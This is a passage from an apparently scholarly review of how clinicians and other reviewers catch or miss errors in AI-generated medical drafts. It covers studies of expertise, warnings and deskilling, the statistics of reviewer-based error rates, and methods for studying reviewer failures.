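Surprisingly, residents with four or five years of training resisted wrong advice better than the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment. One likely reason is that the errors the residents saw were very large, with wrong estimates 33 to 80 percentage points away from the reasonable ones. Another is that the residents read a description of each image, so someone else had already identified its features. An advanced resident who reads that a lump has spiky edges, a classic sign of cancer, can tell that a very low estimate is absurd, but with a real mammogram she would first have to notice the edges.

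The early-stage residents had some doubts about the wrong estimates, giving them a median confidence of 3 on a five-point scale, compared with 4 for the right ones. They apparently lacked the knowledge to act on those doubts. Advanced residents gave the wrong estimates a median of 1. However, this experiment also had no unaided scores, and with only ten residents in each group, the size of the difference is uncertain.

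Other studies mostly suggest that expertise offers some protection against AI errors. In a study of radiographers and students, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among the students and 4.3% among the radiographers. In the dermatology study by Xu and colleagues, physicians deferred to the AI somewhat less than medical students did. Schlicker and colleagues found no benefit of experience when participants assessed heart sounds, but only 11 of their participants were experienced physicians.

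Experience may protect people less when an AI fails to point something out. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from the British health service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. A lack of skill cannot explain the fall, because the same readers examined the cases both ways. Being able to recognise a cancer is little help if a reader stops searching the parts of the image that the AI left unmarked.

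Hospitals would lose much of AI's benefit if they kept it away from junior staff. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of collapsed lungs, points out that the least experienced readers gain the most from correct AI advice and lose the most from wrong advice. Experts can gain a lot too. Emergency medicine specialists in that study improved by 42.6 percentage points on subtle cases.

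### Does AI training help?

Courses on AI could teach reviewers how models fail and give them practice at checking their output. Wrong advice still misled some physicians in the Lahore trials, although all of them had received AI training. The trials had no untrained group, so they could not measure how much training helps.

The first trial included no untrained physicians, so it did not measure whether training reduced the harm from flawed advice. The trained physicians scored 14 points lower with partly flawed advice than with unaltered advice. If untrained physicians had lost 25 points, the course would have prevented 11 points of harm, but if they had also lost 14, it would have prevented none. They might even have lost less, say 8 points, because a course that teaches people to write good prompts could also make them trust the answers more.

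A search of PubMed, the main index of medical research, found no trial that randomly assigned reviewers to AI training or no training and then compared how many errors they caught. Such a trial may exist in computer science, where researchers often publish in places PubMed does not cover.

Comparing trials does not show whether training helps physicians catch AI errors. GPT-4 barely helped the physicians in the trial by Goh and colleagues, which did not test training, while GPT-4o greatly helped the trained physicians in the earlier Lahore trial. The course might explain the larger benefit, but the Lahore physicians also started much lower, at 43% instead of 74%, and had more room to improve. The comparison also concerns how well physicians use good advice, which a course could improve without helping them notice bad advice.

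The programmers who supervised a coding agent caught more silent defects after seeing how their first programs had performed, which is the best hint that practice helps. But every participant received that feedback, so this study also lacked an untrained group.

Zwaan and co-authors argue that a colleague's wrong advice would mislead physicians too, so a course about AI may also be too narrow. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a supporting experiment in which physicians were given the same wrong advice, presented as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

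*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (Vaishya and Vaish, 2026) proposes a different kind of course. It distinguishes AI fluency, which is knowing how to use AI well, from AI independence, which is being able to practise safely when AI is unavailable or wrong. Trainee surgeons would regularly work out their own diagnosis and plan, then see the AI's recommendation and explain where it might be wrong. Examiners would include cases where the AI and an expert disagree. This would give trainees direct practice in checking AI recommendations, but the proposal comes from an editorial that includes no test of it.

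### What a general warning can change

Warnings are much cheaper than courses, and many chatbots already display them. A general warning is the same for every draft, so it contains no information about which drafts are wrong. It can therefore lower a reviewer's response criterion while leaving her sensitivity (d′) unchanged.

Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 checks 1,000 drafts, 50 of which are wrong. Before she is warned, she catches half the errors. The table compares a warning that changes only her criterion with an improvement in her sensitivity that lets her catch the same number of errors.

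| | d′ | Wrong drafts flagged (of 50) | Right drafts flagged (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 1.5 | 25 | 63 |
| Lower criterion | 1.5 | 35 | 151 |
| Higher sensitivity | 2.0 | 35 | 63 |

With the lower criterion, she catches about ten more errors but raises 88 more false alarms. After enough false alarms, she may start to ignore the warning. A study of warnings therefore has to report false alarms to tell the second row from the third.

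A warning could also raise her sensitivity indirectly, by leading her to open a record she would otherwise have left closed. This presumably depends on how easy the record is to open and understand.

### Three experiments with an easy task

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested warnings on a task that people could do well alone. Participants pretended to diagnose a fictional disease by judging whether tissue samples contained more dark or light cells, which required no medical training. A simulated AI labelled each of 60 samples. It was wrong about all ten samples of one kind, which had a 60:40 split of colours. Participants then judged another 25 samples without the AI.

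In the first experiment, the warning was that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. In the other two, it was a general statement that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | Participants | AI on: warned | AI on: not warned | AI off: warned | AI off: not warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
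| 1 | 175 | 13% | 29% | 7% | 19% |
| 2 | 198 | 17% | 30% | 14% | 28% |
| 3 | 243 | 32% | 35% | 15% | 24% |

Another group in the first experiment learned that 80% of the recommendations were correct, which is the same information framed positively. They misclassified 20% of these samples while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasise an AI's errors than its accuracy, but the two informed groups did not differ significantly, so the evidence for this advice is weak.

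Participants who received no information still knew that the AI made mistakes. On average, they estimated that it was wrong 22% of the time, closer to the true figure of 17% than the estimate of either informed group. The warning may have made those who received it more careful from the start, since it must have done something other than correct their idea of the error rate.

The second and third experiments used the same warning with very different results. A rough pooling of the two suggests that the warning reduced errors by about nine percentage points while the AI was on, with a 95% confidence interval from one to 16. In the third experiment, people who never had AI help misclassified only 4% of these samples in the first phase, while those with AI help made eight times as many errors even after reading the warning.

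The opposite 60:40 samples, which the AI labelled correctly, can show whether the warning changed the criterion or sensitivity (d′). In the second experiment, warned and unwarned participants both went against the AI on about 6% of these samples. The warning therefore increased hits without increasing false alarms, and the group averages imply that d′ rose from about 2.1 to 2.5. In the third experiment, d′ did not rise. A warning could plausibly improve sensitivity somewhat in this task, because a participant who doubts the label can check it by looking at the cells below.

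### Urging people to distrust AI

Checking was harder in the experiments in *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025). Some of the 131 participants judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated, and the others sorted geometric shapes by rules they had to work out from examples. Everyone first did their task alone. In a later session, a simulated AI advised them. Its accuracy started at about 90%, fell in steps to about 45%, and then recovered.

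The researchers told all participants that the AI was good but could make errors. They also told about half to stay cautious, to decide for themselves when to rely on the advice, and to treat their own intuition as a useful sign of an error. These extra instructions made almost no difference.

| | Urged to be cautious | Not urged |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice | 55.8% | 54.0% |
| Rejected right advice | 14.9% | 14.1% |

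These rates give a d′ of about 1.2 in both groups. The cautious group rejected slightly more of both right and wrong advice, as expected from a small change in criterion. Peters and Scharlau compared each person's performance with and without AI, and found that cautious participants benefited slightly less from right advice, while wrong advice harmed the two groups about equally. Only one of the four versions of the experiment showed the expected benefit.

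The result seems to conflict with Vicente and Matute's first two experiments, but the studies made different comparisons. Vicente and Matute's unwarned participants heard nothing about errors, whereas everyone in Peters and Scharlau's study knew that the AI could err. A first mention of errors may help more than a stronger reminder. The tasks also differed in how well people could check the advice. Somebody who can't tell a real face from a generated one may become more suspicious of the AI after a warning, but still won't know which answer is right.

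If a clinician reviewing an AI draft has the prescription on her screen, a warning might lead her to check the prescription against the letter and find the methotrexate error. If she is judging a suggested diagnosis in a field she doesn't know well, the same warning might only make her reject more suggestions, including good ones.

### Losing the skill to check

In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people who had used the AI without a warning still misclassified 24% of the relevant samples after it was switched off, compared with 6% for people who had never used it. Those who had used it seem to have learned its mistake. It is unclear whether the warning reduced this effect, because the warned group did not differ significantly from either of the others. Reviewers may also forget how to do the work themselves. If knowledge and experience help people catch AI errors, reviewers who lose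 skill would catch fewer of them.

The main evidence for such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the large bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. It then switched on or off automatically depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

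The share of colonoscopies that found at least one adenoma fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% to 22.4%. The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. But the study was not randomised, and a lot changed at the clinics between the two periods. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

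The study's figures give further reasons for caution. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is below the 28.4% found without AI in the first period. Trials have found that this kind of AI raises detection by about eight percentage points, so the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may instead exaggerate AI's benefit, because using AI makes doctors worse at finding adenomas without it.

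The fall was also largest in the two clinics that had found the most adenomas at the start, at 8.4 and 12.1 points, compared with less than four in each of the other two. Unusually high rates tend to drop back by chance, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so there is no sign that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths.

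In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may redirect their attention when a tool takes over part of a task. An endoscopist might spend less effort spotting growths and more on exposing the whole bowel wall. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and two colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for better trials.

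*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later study in Norway, found no clear loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
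| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. However, the confidence interval for the experienced doctors is also consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unaided detection, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. But the study took place at a single centre, and the team included developers of the AI. Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill.

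The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss may be temporary. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when AI was marking growths. Doctors who get used to waiting for the marks may search less on days when the AI is off, and return to normal some time after they stop using AI altogether.

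For people who review AI output, such a habit could matter as much as a real loss of skill, because they work with the AI every day. Van de Sande and colleagues, like Vaishya and Vaish, recommend regular practice with the AI switched off. That might preserve a doctor's ability to find a growth or reach a diagnosis alone, but she would still have to use that ability when the AI is on.

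## What evaluations of medical AI leave out about the reviewer

In the experiments on expertise and warnings, researchers knew where the errors were and measured how many people caught. In most evaluations of medical AI, clinicians grade a model's answers or notes, and researchers report the faults the clinicians find as the model's error rate. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, for example, asked 15 cardiac surgeons to rate ten AI summaries of hospital stays for correctness, completeness and other qualities. The average rating was at least 3 out of 5 on every quality. If the surgeons overlooked a wrong drug in a summary, its correctness score would be too high, and the ratings would not reveal the mistake.

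### One number for two error rates

Suppose that a share p of a model's drafts is wrong. The reviewer flags some of those, and also flags some drafts that are right, so

observed error rate = p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate.

If 10% of drafts are wrong and a reviewer has a hit rate of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, she flags 6% of all drafts correctly and 4.5% incorrectly, so the observed error rate is 10.5%. This is close to the true rate only because her misses and false alarms nearly cancel, which they don't at other error rates. She misses four in ten of the wrong drafts, and about 43% of the drafts she flags are fine.

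| True error rate | Observed error rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | 6.1% |
| 5% | 7.8% |
| 10% | 10.5% |
| 20% | 16.0% |
| 30% | 21.5% |

This reviewer overstates the error rates of good models and understates those of bad ones. A model with one-fifteenth as many errors as another would appear to have more than a quarter as many. The observed error rate can also change when the model's accuracy doesn't. If a new version of the 20% model wrote so persuasively that the reviewer's hit rate fell to 0.40, its observed error rate would drop from 16% to 12%.

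A researcher who knows the reviewer's hit and false-alarm rates can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

p = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate).

An observed rate of 10.5% then gives a true rate of 0.055 ÷ 0.55, or 10%. This estimate is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 0.08 instead of 0.05, the same observed rate would imply a true rate of only 4.8%.

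Real reviewers differ far more than that. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, planted errors in reports written by people and asked 12 radiologists to find them. The weakest, a resident, caught 36% of the errors, and the best, a senior radiologist, caught 94%. They wrongly flagged 2% to 8% of the reports. Half of the reports contained errors, so catch rates might well be lower in ordinary work, where errors are rarer. To apply the formula to a model, researchers therefore need rates from the same reviewers on similar material, which they can get by planting errors.

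### The UC Davis pilot and a simulation

The two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, used the ordinary design, without seeded errors. The 31 volunteer physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. Taylor and colleagues asked each physician to evaluate 20 of their own drafts, but most evaluated fewer, for a total of 356, or 4.7% of the notes. The physicians reported omissions in 18% of these drafts and hallucinations, meaning content that nobody had discussed, in 11.5%. In 9.3%, they reported that the draft included something from the conversation by accident or attributed it to the wrong person.

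The physicians were in a good position to judge the draft because they had been at the visit, but they had to rely on memory. They typically did the evaluation about four hours after the visit, and the survey did not have them compare the draft with a recording. Entering the answers took a median of 38 seconds, although that may not include reading the note. The survey defined an omission as something the physician would have included if she had written the note without AI, so she could not report anything she had forgotten by the time she did the evaluation.

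In 94.7% of the notes, the physician reported no error that she considered a serious risk. Taylor and colleagues put this less precisely, concluding that those notes were free from significant errors.

A simulation that relied less on memory found errors in 70% of draft notes, whereas physicians at Davis had reported a concern of any kind in 32%. For *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025), researchers turned 11 real consultations into scripts. Medical residents read the doctor's part aloud, a researcher read the patient's, and one of two commercial AI scribes wrote the note. The residents then checked the 44 drafts and found 127 errors in 31 of them. Of these errors, 88 were omissions.

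The Davis physicians may have missed more than half of the faulty notes, but the available figures can't establish this. If 70% of their notes were also faulty and they had a false-alarm rate of 5%, their hit rate would have been about 44%. But the two projects tested different notes, and the Davis drafts may have been better. The residents also counted irrelevant or misplaced text as an error, which accounts for 19 of the 127 errors, and nobody measured the hit rate of the reviewers who produced the 70% figure.

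Biro suspects that omissions are the hardest errors to notice, because clinicians have to recall what is missing. If so, the 18% for omissions is the Davis figure most likely to be too low. The radiologists' results give a rough idea of how much this could matter. With the best radiologist's hit and false-alarm rates, 18% observed would mean 17% true, and with the weakest radiologist's rates it would mean 44%. The corresponding range for hallucinations is 10% to 24%. (These are illustrations, since proofreading a radiology report is a different task from remembering a consultation.)

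### Why the share of text edited is a poor substitute

Hospitals can automatically measure how much physicians edit drafts, which makes editing an attractive substitute for grading. At Davis, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words in a draft. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, a spread that is hard to explain by differences in the scribe's accuracy alone.

The ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words but reported no errors in the 26 notes they evaluated. Family doctors changed a median of 8.3% and reported some of the worst notes in the pilot. There were only three ear, nose and throat specialists, and the editing figures don't necessarily come from the notes they evaluated. Still, these specialists were evidently rewriting for reasons other than the errors the survey asked about. A physician who deletes "the patient has diabetes"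 from a 400-word note that incorrectly includes it corrects a dangerous error by changing about 1% of the text.

Taylor and colleagues suggest that trends in editing could give early warning of a change in physicians' vigilance. A fall in editing could mean that physicians have stopped checking, but editing would also fall if the scribe improved.

### Why agreement is not detection

When several reviewers grade the same output, researchers usually report how often they agree. Suppose two reviewers each have the hit rate of 0.60 and false-alarm rate of 0.05 used above, and make their mistakes independently. If 10% of drafts are wrong, they will agree on 87% of drafts, mainly because both pass most of the correct ones. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when reviewers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree, would be about 0.29. If they made exactly the same mistakes,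 kappa would be 1, but each would still miss 40% of the errors.

In a study by Shen and colleagues, two of the radiologists caught 69% and 66% of the planted errors, but their agreement on which errors they caught was barely above chance (kappa = 0.02).

The figure also depends on what counts as agreement. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), two clinicians rated AI triage tools on a six-point scale. They gave the same score 48.7% of the time and came within one point 88.8% of the time. For diagnostic accuracy, they gave the same score only 25% of the time. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports agreement of 0.77 between clinicians after correcting for chance, which researchers usually consider good. Yet the most common disagreement was between a clinician who rated a response "best practice" and one who saw a high potential for harm.

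Two reviewers can agree on a verdict for different reasons. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) examines this possibility by comparing clinicians with language models used as judges. If one reviewer calls an answer incomplete because it omits a drug interaction and another does so because it omits a follow-up visit, their verdicts match even though each missed the omission the other found.

Disagreement is more informative, because if a question has a right answer, at least one of two people who disagree about it must be wrong. The largest body of such evidence comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of chatbot answers to health questions. Physicians judged whether each answer met a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.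 Nearly all cases had two graders, so if each case has a right answer, at least about 11% of the grades must be wrong. The true figure would be higher if physicians often made the same mistake.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades. This figure measures how much physicians differ in average leniency, so it doesn't show whether they are equally able to tell good answers from bad. The physician and the criterion together left about 82% of the variation unexplained. Some of that could come from individual physicians grading inconsistently, which can't be measured from these data because no physician graded a case twice.

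Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where there was no such uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty made almost no difference, at 13.4%. Giving graders more of the patient's history might therefore reduce disagreement more than telling them to be careful.

A model grader can still miss the errors physicians miss, because researchers usually validate it against physicians. In *MeditronFO* (2026), a model grader scored 0.698 for agreement with HealthBench's physician grades, slightly above the physicians' own 0.672. A model could reach that score and still miss every error that the physicians all miss. Graders also depend on the checklist they receive. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted medical errors in chatbot answers and had a model grade them with the checklists from HealthBench and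 similar benchmarks. The scores often stayed the same, in one case after a hundredfold error in a dose. Checklists worked best when they named the specific fact to check, but their writers can't do that for errors they don't expect.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

If two reviewers work separately, researchers can estimate how many errors both missed by comparing which errors each one found. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count animals they can't see all at once.

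Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors in a set of notes and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The first reviewer found 6 of the second's 10 errors, which suggests that she catches about 60% of errors. Her 12 errors should then be about 60% of the total, so the total is about 20. In general,

estimated total = (errors found by the first × errors found by the second) ÷ errors found by both.

Together the reviewers found 16 different errors (12 + 10 − 6), so about 4 remain. This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. One more error in common would lower the estimated total from 20 to 17, and one fewer would raise it to 24. The method also assumes that every reported error is real, so someone has to remove the false alarms first.

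The more serious weakness is the assumption that the reviewers miss errors independently. Suppose the notes contain 30 errors, 10 of which are omissions that neither reviewer could notice without the recording. The reviewers could still find 12 and 10 of the other 20, with 6 in common. The estimate would again be 20 errors in total, but the reviewers would have missed 14 errors rather than the estimated 4.

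This happens even if every error can be caught, as long as some are harder than others for both reviewers. Suppose each reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each of 20 easy errors and a 10% chance of catching each of 20 hard ones. On average, each reviewer finds 20 errors, and about 16 of those are found by both. Together they find about 24 of the 40 errors and miss about 16. But the estimated total is also about 24, so the review looks nearly complete.

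If both reviewers have the same hit rate h, and κ is the kappa between them calculated over the real errors alone, the estimate comes out at roughly this fraction of the true total:

h ÷ (h + κ × (1 − h)).

If both reviewers had a hit rate of 0.60 and their kappa was 0.02, like that of the two radiologists who found different errors, the estimate would be 99% of the true total. With the same hit rate and a kappa of 0.66, the highest between any two of Shen's radiologists, it would be 69%. Evaluations usually present high agreement as a strength, but it makes this estimate too low. It would make sense to pair reviewers who are likely to miss different errors, such as the physician who saw the patient and someone who checks the draft against the recording. But if their strengths differed so much that they rarely found the same errors, the estimate would be too high.

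### What evaluations report about their reviewers

The corrections need information that few evaluations collect. The table compares five from 2025 and 2026.

| Evaluation | Reviewers' catch rate on known errors | Other information about the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, physicians' grades | No | Anonymous codes, from which Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer specialties |
| NOHARM, expert ratings | No | Specialty and agreement |
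| GPT-4 summaries of patient records | No | Two training workshops and guesses about who wrote each summary |
| UC Davis pilot | No | Specialty, delay after the visit and time to enter answers |
| Planted errors in radiology reports | Yes, 36% to 94% | Seniority, agreement and reading time |

None of the five evaluations measured the reviewers' fatigue, trust in AI or personality. Only one measured what share of errors reviewers caught, because its purpose was to compare people with a model at finding errors.

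*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes NOHARM, a benchmark of potentially harmful medical advice. Physicians gave 12,747 ratings of how appropriate tests, drugs and other actions were for particular patients, and an automated grader compared models' advice with those ratings. The experts were "concordant" on 95.5% of clearly appropriate or inappropriate actions, but ratings of 7, 8 and 9 on a nine-point scale counted as agreement. The benchmark has no separate answer key that could reveal mistakes the experts shared.

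In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025), seven general practitioners, all co-authors of the paper, rated summaries without being told whether a clinician or GPT-4 had written them. They correctly guessed which it was about 90% of the time, so their opinions of AI, including how much they trusted it, could have affected their ratings. They noted 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. These counts are evidence of similar accuracy only if the raters were equally good at finding errors in both.

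Some evaluations disclose such gaps. *Doctorina MedBench* (2026) states that it does not report its automated evaluator's sensitivity to important errors, and that the physicians who reviewed its scoring were neither independent nor blinded. In *ClinicalBench* (2026), the physician who checked the main set of answers was also the author and designer of the system, although two outside physicians took part in a further check.

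Larger reviews suggest the five evaluations are not unusual. In *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Yang, Ko and Woo (2026) examined 71 studies in which people graded medical output from language models. Most panels had five or fewer members, and reviewers' subjectivity was among the main limitations the studies acknowledged. *Assessing the information quality of AI-generated patient educational materials for diabetes* covered 24 evaluations. Only 10 gave a statistic for agreement among graders, and 14 either did not hide the source of the text from graders or did not say whether they had.

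Reviewer fatigue is an obvious omission. For *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions*, two reviewers each scored 6,600 responses, which would take 110 hours at one minute per response. The researchers checked quality with kappa, a measure of agreement between reviewers that would not necessarily fall if both became less careful. *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, which proposes a framework for expert grading, lists differences between raters and changes over time as topics for future research.

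Training gets more attention. The three rheumatologists who graded consent forms for *Quality, readability, and information fidelity* first had a two-hour training session with practice scoring and discussion. Such training should make graders apply the scale the same way, but without known errors in the forms, nobody can tell whether it also helps them catch more errors.

Some research on medical AI does examine the people who use it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, 86 of which compared performance with and without it. Trust was measured in 57 studies, mostly through questionnaires, but only six assessed whether it matched the AI's performance. Thirty-five mentioned training as a condition for success. Only 11 of the 140 concerned documentation and administration, where staff check and sign AI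 drafts.

Researchers who study how clinicians use AI often measure the clinicians themselves, so the claim that the reviewer is largely unexamined is too broad. Researchers seldom do this when they ask clinicians to grade AI, but those grading studies produce the error rates that a hospital is likely to see when it chooses an AI scribe.

### When the model is tested without its users

Many evaluations test a model without people using it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues tested how well scores from such evaluations predict what happens when people use the model. They gave 1,298 members of the public medical scenarios and asked them to identify the likely condition and decide what to do, such as whether to seek care. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used any source they liked.

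| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People who used the models did no better than the control group on either task. The models' near-perfect score for identifying conditions was a particularly poor predictor of how people would do with them, since people using the same models scored about 60 points lower. Tests of medical knowledge and conversations with simulated patients did not predict these failures either.

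Bean and colleagues attribute the problem to the interaction between people and models. A person might leave out an important symptom, or might receive the right answer and not recognise it. The results don't measure how often people accept a model's errors, and many participants probably failed to benefit from correct information the model could have given. The results also come from lay people using models that are now old.

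Physicians did benefit from a newer model, but less than they could have. Wu and colleagues randomly varied whether 101 American generalists could use GPT-5.4 while writing plans for patients whose doctors had asked a specialist for advice. Access to the model improved the plans, but the physicians still scored below many AI systems working alone. They often left out appropriate recommendations from GPT-5.4. Plans that also included everything it suggested would have scored higher than both the physicians' actual plans and the model's advice to them.

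That comparison may exaggerate the loss. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automated grader often penalised plans for implying a step without stating it. A physician could lose points for not mentioning a routine follow-up visit that any colleague would arrange.

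## How to study why reviewers miss errors

Researchers who ask clinicians to grade AI output seldom measure how many errors those clinicians can find. Explaining why a clinician missed an error takes even more information, because a review can fail at any step from reading the line to correcting it, and no single method covers all of these steps. In the earlier example, a doctor might sign the discharge letter that tells a patient with arthritis to take methotrexate every day instead of once a week.

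### Planting the error

When researchers plant errors themselves, they know for certain that there was something to miss. Shen and colleagues planted 127 errors in 100 radiology reports, with no more than two per report, and left another 100 unchanged. Three readers independently checked that the reports contained no other errors. This check matters because a reviewer who correctly found an unplanned error would otherwise be marked as raising a false alarm.

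When a reviewer misses a planted error, the result shows that the review failed, but not at which step. Planted errors can also differ from the ones a model makes. Shen and colleagues based theirs on common mistakes in radiology reports, including misspellings from typing Chinese quickly, which a language model is unlikely to make often.

In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024), Hunter, Moulange and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to give a false answer and make it convincing. It attributed an unusual heart sound to the wrong heart condition. Producing errors this way is quick, but a model told to mislead may write more persuasive errors than a model that is simply mistaken. It is safer to collect errors that models have made in real drafts and plant them in other drafts.

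### Watching the reviewer

An eye tracker can record whether the doctor's gaze rested on the word "daily". If it never did, she almost certainly didn't read the word. But she may still have looked at the word without taking it in, like the radiologists who looked straight at the gorilla without noticing it.

Researchers also count fixations as a sign of mental effort, but these counts are harder to interpret. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tracked the eyes of 76 dermatologists who diagnosed moles with help from an AI. When the AI gave no explanation, they averaged 19.6 fixations on images where they disagreed with it and 14.2 where they agreed. Difficult images also attracted more fixations, and people are probably more likely to disagree about difficult images, so the gap doesn't show that looking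 harder helps doctors resist an AI. Counts from different devices are also not comparable. On images where doctor and AI agreed, webcams recorded an average of 8.2 fixations and dedicated trackers 19.4.

Interaction logs are better evidence of whether a reviewer checked for errors and corrected them. If the doctor never opened the prescription, she didn't check the letter against it. If she changed "daily" to "weekly" and then saved the old version, the log will show both actions.

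Researchers can misread logs when they count activity without examining its purpose. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, studies of AI-drafted replies to patients commonly measure message length and how much of the text clinicians change. Neither measure shows whether a clinician corrected a dose or made the greeting friendlier. Dissanayake and colleagues avoided this problem by reading all 216 messages that participants sent to the coding agent and classifying each by its purpose. The classification still required judgement, as a second rater agreed with only 75% of the classifications in a sample.

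Heart rate and breathing reveal the least about the steps of a review. A doctor's pulse might quicken because she has spotted the dose, is short of time or has just climbed the stairs. In the coding study, these readings did not distinguish success from failure, and the pulse signal from participants' smart glasses was too noisy to use.

### Asking the reviewer

If a doctor thinking aloud says "daily, that's odd" and then moves on, researchers learn that she doubted the dose but didn't check it, which a log would not show. But speaking slows people down, and a doctor who hears herself say "daily" may notice an error she would have missed in silence. Researchers can test for this by having another group review the same letters silently. They should also be careful when interpreting silences, because an expert may accept or reject a line too quickly to comment on it.

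In a critical incident interview, a person reconstructs one occasion in detail. This can reveal causes that nobody thought to build into an experiment, such as the distraction that led the staff member in London to save the wrong version of a record. It can also reveal deliberate choices. One person who knowingly skipped checks told Dissanayake and colleagues that this was "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness.

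These interviews can only cover errors that somebody eventually found, which are probably the more obvious ones. Interviewees also know the outcome, and may remember doubts they didn't have. Statements about future behaviour are even weaker evidence. *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation* quotes a junior doctor who had seen AI-written notes in a simulation and said "you need to go back and review everything". That is a sensible rule, but the quote doesn't show that the doctor would follow it on a busy ward.

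The wording of a question matters too. In the heart-sound experiment, Schlicker and colleagues asked participants an open question, then asked directly about changes in the system. Three times as many participants reported a decline in response to the direct question as to the open one. Some may have noticed it earlier without thinking to mention it, while others may have taken the hint. Asking the direct question to people whose AI had not got worse would have shown how many "yes" answers came from the hint.

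On workload scales, people rate things like mental demand, time pressure and frustration. These ratings describe the conditions of a review better than its quality, since a doctor may report a low workload because the letter was easy to review or because she didn't check it. Perceived workload can also differ from measured workload. According to the review of patient messaging, many clinicians felt that AI drafts reduced their burden, but the measured time savings were inconsistent.

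Reviewers' ratings of their own thoroughness may be more useful. Participants in the coding study rated their thoroughness 4.14 out of 5 on average for the silent defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. These ratings worked for comparing one person's tasks but not for comparing people, because those who generally rated themselves higher were not reliably more thorough.

### Never read, or read and accepted?

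A recognition test can help distinguish a doctor who skipped the methotrexate line from one who read and accepted it. After the doctor has reviewed all the letters, researchers show her two versions of the line, one with "daily" and one with "weekly", and ask which she saw.

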